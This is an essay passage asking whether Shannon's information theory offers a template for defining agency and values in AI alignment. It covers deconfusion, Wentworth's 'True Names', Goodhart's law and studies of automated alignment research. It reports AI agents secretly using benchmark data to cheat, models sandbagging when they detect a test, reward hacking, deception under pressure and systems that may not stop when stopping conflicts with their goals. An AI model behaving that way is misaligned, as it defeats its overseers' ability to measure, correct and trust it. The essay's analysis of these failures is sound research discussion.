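Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, looks for weaker conditions that more data would satisfy. In one example, each observation is the sum of two rolls from a set of biased dice. Someone who sees enough sums can work out the bias of every die, so any two good descriptions should contain the same biases. Eisenstat calls such examples somewhat artificial and would like better ones. In a random walk, where each position is one step up or down from the last, two good descriptions may divide the time into different intervals. Their variables do not match one to one, but a few variables from one description are usually enough to determine a variable in the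 other. Eisenstat notes that these weaker conditions have no clear connection with compression yet.

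## What alignment researchers have taken from Shannon, and whether it holds

Many researchers who apply information measures to agency believe that nobody can reliably build safe AI without exact definitions of words such as "goal" and "optimization". They support this with cases from the history of science in which a vague idea became precise. Some cite Shannon, but others appeal to precise concepts in general without mentioning him.

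### Deconfusion

When Soares explained deconfusion in 2018, his main example was infinity, and he did not mention Shannon. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty, he could think clearly about infinity because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out. His other examples include James Clerk Maxwell, who condensed Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electromagnetism into a few equations.

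Soares thinks "optimization" and "aiming" an AI are still confused ideas. For example, it is hard to say what a program would need in order to reason about the world itself. A program that plays Go reasons only about the board, which is one reason nobody expects it to take over the world. What it lacks can't be an accurate theory of the universe, since ancient humans reasoned well without one.

Soares's example of progress is logical induction, the institute's theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. He did not expect machine-learning researchers to use it, but he valued it because nobody could have written down any such theory a few years earlier. Shannon met a much higher standard, since engineers could use his theorems to calculate a limit for a particular line. Soares added that most of his colleagues did not expect a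 solution to alignment to be as compact as Maxwell's equations.

The term "deconfusion" has since spread, and the LessWrong forum's *Deconfusion* page now lists posts on ethics, evolution and strategy. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher trained in theoretical computer science, argued in 2021 that deconfusion always needs an application, even if the application is only to satisfy curiosity. He compared his own work, clarifying other researchers' ideas for their purposes, to that of an applied mathematician in Shannon's sense.

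In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, Shimi (2021) warned against rushing to a formula. He had done so himself with goal-directedness, and had then studied his definition without properly checking whether it matched the idea. He also thought that mathematically trained researchers overvalue elegance and generality, when accuracy matters more. In a comment on the post, Wentworth advised working through at least three very different uses of a concept before trying to unify them. Shannon's work fits this advice well, since he used the same formula for a codebreaker's uncertainty, the length of a compressed message and the losses on a noisy line.

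### Wentworth's "True Names"

Among alignment researchers, Wentworth has appealed to Shannon most directly. In an essay on ad hoc definitions, he told a fable in which Bell engineers rely on zero correlation to keep military messages secret, until Shannon advises them to aim for zero mutual information instead.

Wentworth compares the arguments for a definition to a set of equations, and the definition to their solution. The arguments for correlation as a measure of information have many solutions, because the correlation between e^X and e^Y satisfies them equally well. Shannon's argument has only one solution, because it describes mutual information as the average number of binary digits a sender saves in sending X when the receiver already knows Y, and that description determines the formula.

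The contrast is fair, but the description determines the formula only because it specifies a task. If the task is to send messages with no possibility of error, the right measure is the zero-error capacity, which can differ from the largest mutual information. The real history is also weaker evidence for the value of definitions than the fable is. SIGSALY's engineers protected speech with a random key two years before Shannon wrote out his proof that such keys are secure.

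*Why Agent Foundations?* also uses mutual information as its main example, though it never mentions Shannon. Wentworth calls such a definition a "True Name", meaning a mathematical formulation that still works when someone optimizes hard for it. A proxy stops working once people aim for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. In one story, Soviet planners reward a factory for the number of nails it makes and get tiny, useless ones, then reward total weight and get lumps of steel.

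Wentworth applies this to a simple plan for alignment, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and train an AI to seek the good ones. The plan can fail because people sometimes label bad outcomes as good, so the AI learns to make things look good. It can also fail because the AI learns a goal that matches the labels only in situations like those it trained on. A True Name for human values might solve the labelling problem. True Names for "goal" and "optimizer" would let researchers inspect a trained system for goals they did not intend.

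A definition doesn't have to be perfect for this purpose. Suppose a company scores plans from 0 to 100, and every score is within 3 points of the plan's true worth. If the company picks the plan with the highest score, that plan may be overrated by up to 3 points and the best plan underrated by up to 3, so the company loses at most 6 points. Wentworth concludes that the danger comes from proxies that are accurate for familiar plans and badly wrong for unusual ones.

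One reader objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information by measurement. If two independent coins are each flipped three times and both land heads, heads, tails, the mutual information estimated from those flips is 0.92 bits, although the true value is zero. The reply was that engineers can reason from the design of their equipment, just as programmers avoid infinite loops without having a general test for them. This works better for a radio than for a neural network, because engineers know what each part of a radio does.

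### Momentum or fitness?

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether rationality is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a simple equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but it depends on the whole organism and its environment, so no biologist can write a simple equation for it in terms of more basic traits. Ngo thought intelligence was messy in the same way. He also doubted that a person's values have one correct extension to new situations, since evolution gave people a jumble of moral intuitions that may contradict each other. He now holds something close to the view he was criticising.

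His contrast allows for a theory with simple laws and messy inputs. If one strain of bacteria leaves 10 per cent more offspring than its rivals, the ratio of its numbers to theirs grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. A strain that starts as 1 per cent of the population will make up half of it after about 48 generations. Biologists can calculate this exactly, but they have to measure the 10 per cent. Similarly, the formula for entropy in information theory fits on one line, but nobody can write down the probabilities of English, and language models with billions of parameters only approximate them.

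*We are confused about agency* suggests something like this by comparing agency to life, which takes many forms that all obey the same thermodynamic limits. Ashby's law and the data-rate theorems are limits of this kind, and they apply to a controller whether or not anyone calls it an agent. The essay also recommends stating specific confusions instead of calling agency as a whole confusing.

Other researchers want to measure and train real models without first defining agency or values. The UK AI Security Institute's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* proposes turning alignment's conceptual problems into concrete tasks that researchers can measure. This approach has good historical support. Vail designed an efficient telegraph code just by counting the type in a printer's cases, and Bell's engineers built pulse-code modulation before they had a theory of channel capacity. Physicists knew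 the laws behind protein folding for decades, but no one could predict the shapes of most proteins well until AlphaFold, a trained network. A developer can likewise count how often a model lies under pressure and train it to lie less, without defining what a goal is.

This approach depends on noticing failures. A telephone customer hears a bad line at once, but people may give high ratings to an AI whose answers only look good. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues note in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that many safety benchmarks duplicate one another, and that a model may underperform on purpose when it detects a test.

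Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, takes the opposite approach and plans no experiments. He argues that the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, and that current models do not display the phenomenon he is studying. He compares his work to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing developed in 1936 without experiments. One reader replied that computation may be unusually easy to formalize, and that Altair could test a theory of agents on humans and current AI models. Another defended him by listing information theory among the concepts that came from mathematical and philosophical thinking. That is only partly right, because although Shannon did not find H by experiment, he worked among engineers whose systems already traded bandwidth against noise at known rates.

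### What Shannon had to work with

Information was a promising subject for a mathematical theory for several reasons:

- Engineers already had partial measures, such as bandwidth, the signal-to-noise ratio and Hartley's logarithm.
- They could judge success without a theory of information, by comparing the received text with the original.
- They could ignore meaning, the most troublesome aspect of information, and still do their job.
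- A theorem connected the new quantity to that job.
- They had working telegraphs, telephones and radios to check the theory against.

Shannon's other advantages were there before he started, but he had to prove the theorem himself. If another field lacks such a theorem, that may only mean nobody has found one yet.

### Agency

Researchers have several partial measures of agency, but these agree less than Nyquist's and Hartley's measures of information did. Optimization power depends on what would have happened without the agent's actions, while empowerment doesn't take the agent's goals into account.

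Anyone can see whether a controller keeps a machine within a centimetre of its target. A claim that a trained network has a hidden goal is much harder to check, because people who disagree about what a goal is will also disagree about whether the network has one. But if researchers infer a model's goal in one setting and use it to predict what the model will do in another, they can check the prediction without agreeing on what a goal is.

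Researchers can probably leave out consciousness. In a dialogue that Wentworth wrote to explain his method, a philosopher objects that wanting something is not purely a matter of behaviour, but agrees to proceed as if it were. This does no harm when the task is to predict a chess program's moves. Leaving out the system's internal workings as well would be a more serious omission, because a simple reflex and a flexible plan can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change.

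Some parts of the subject have theorems, such as the data-rate theorems and *The Telephone Theorem*, but nobody has proved that a measure of goal-directedness is the exact limit on a task people care about.

Working systems are now plentiful, which weakens Altair's case against experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work as researchers for up to 48 hours at a time. They found that the agents cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 recorded runs, for example by secretly using benchmark data to get a better score. These agents may differ from the ones Altair worries about, but a theory of agency should still apply to a system that secretly breaks a rule to reach its target, just as Shannon's theory applied to ordinary telegraph lines as well as to codes that nobody had yet invented.

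The study of agency is therefore somewhat like the study of information in the 1920s, with partial measures and working systems but no agreement on what task a central theorem should be about.

### Values

Values also have partial measures, such as prices, votes and ratings, but these often fail when someone aims for them. Wentworth points out that competition and reputation eventually gave people good nails, even though nobody had a mathematical theory of markets. This worked because a buyer can hammer in a nail and see whether it holds. Nobody can test an AI's plan for a whole economy that easily, and two people who see the same result may disagree about whether it is good.

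The larger difficulty is deciding what to leave out. Qian follows Shannon explicitly by removing morality, price and psychology from the idea of value. What remains is the rate at which an agent turns a physical resource into progress towards its goal. An assumption about changes of scale then leads to a weighted sum of logarithms:

V = Σ kᵢ ln eᵢ

This derivation resembles Shannon's derivation of H from three conditions, which he said his theory did not need. Qian's measure also takes the agent's goal as given. It could be useful for comparing how efficiently agents pursue their goals, but efficiency doesn't depend on whether the goal is good, and a burglar can be as efficient as a nurse. Alignment researchers also need to know which goal to give an AI.

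The same obstacle applies to a theorem about values. A mathematician would have to state what people value before proving that a system that maximizes some formula will give it to them. Researchers can study families, courts and markets as working systems, but people disagree about how well these work, and much of that disagreement is about values.

### Are values like the meaning that Shannon dropped?

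Shannon's measure of information is the same whether "wheat" in a merchant's telegram refers to wheat or to copper. Measures of agency have a similar limitation. A captain who steers to the second best of eight harbours has the same optimization power whether "best" means safest for the passengers or most convenient for smugglers. The measure captures how well the captain steers, but not whether the harbour is worth reaching. If this is right, a researcher who copies Shannon's method will leave out the values that alignment depends on.

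One reply is Isaac's argument that Shannon's theory already contains an account of content, but that account covers only what a signal indicates. A signalman could know everything a report indicates about a train and still have to decide whether a delay matters more than a risk of collision.

A better reply is that an AI may not need a theory of values. A telephone line can carry a conversation without representing its meaning, because it only has to reproduce what the speaker chose to say. Wentworth similarly suggests that researchers could look for a "pointer" to human values, from which the values could be worked out, or define a substitute such as "corrigibility", an AI's readiness to let people correct it. Alignment would then mean faithfully carrying out other people's choices.

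A telephone engineer can compare the received signal with the original, but people often have no settled wish about a situation they have never considered, so there is no original to compare with. If the AI only has to follow a wish approximately, someone must decide which departures are acceptable. Shannon's theory of approximate copies leaves that decision to the designer, and for an AI it is again a question of values. The reply is strongest for narrow requirements, such as stopping when told to, because observers can check whether a system stopped. Even then, a record of stopping in tests does not guarantee that the system will stop when doing so would interfere more with its goals.

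### How long would it take?

Shannon's paper came 24 years after Nyquist's, and turbo codes came 45 years after that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published its first research agenda in 2014. If alignment research progressed from there at the pace of information theory, it would have its central theorem in 2038 and practical methods close to the theorem's limit in 2083. Forecasts of AI progress leave much less time. Lermen (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60 per cent chance that AI research will need no human involvement by the end of that year.

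The comparison is rough. Few people worked on the problem before 1948. Shannon's formula was also useful long before anyone had codes that approached the limit, because engineers could immediately calculate how far their systems fell short. Those codes took so long partly because they needed faster computers. But Soares expects that some confusions can't be resolved until others have been, which would limit how much a field gains from adding researchers, human or artificial.

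AI already speeds up research where success is easy to score. Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception, which they defined as stating something the model privately knows to be false when under pressure. For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel. They proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time, and read each other's results. For each benchmark, the score was

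(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 on a scale that ends at 1 therefore scores 0.5, because it closed half the remaining gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The best methods closed between 26 per cent of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent (for reward hacking). These methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

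Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods did better. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, so the comparison was unequal. But starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had also found that agents outperformed human researchers on another well-specified problem.

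In the study by Chen and colleagues, people still chose the benchmarks and so decided what counted as deception. This choice can go wrong even when the agents do their work well. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects in which the metrics often missed the spirit of the alignment question. A comment on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives an example from aviation. In the 1980s and 1990s, aircraft flew into the ground even though their autopilots met the specification exactly, because the specification did not cover how pilots might misunderstand the autopilot.

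AI has so far been worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, while Baig and colleagues put human agreement at 77 per cent. Random guessing would do at least as well as the model about 4 per cent of the time, so the result is weak evidence of skill. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

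In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and judging whether a formalization captures the right concern. In March 2026 he thought AI was unlikely to replace human judgement here within 18 months. Participants in the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research* say that training on experiments and proofs may not teach an AI to do conceptual work, but that ordinary science needs such work too, so companies have a commercial reason to make AI good at it.

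More automated research does not necessarily make a mistaken definition easier to find. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AIs doing research could produce a convincing but wrong case for a system's safety without intending to deceive, partly because their errors are related. Suppose each of ten studies has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. All ten will be wrong once in ten billion cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if the errors all come from the same mistaken definition.

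Proofs can help researchers choose a definition as well as work out its consequences. A researcher who proposes a measure of agency can ask an AI to search for cases where the measure gives absurd results, or to prove that it is the exact limit on a stated task. This could shorten the years-long gap between a first proposal and a useful theorem. People still have to check that the task is the one they meant, as Yan and colleagues did when an AI used a weaker definition of "achievable" than they intended. Researchers could compare a definition of agency with the behaviour of real systems. For values, they would first have to agree on what counts as success, and proving theorems faster does not settle that.
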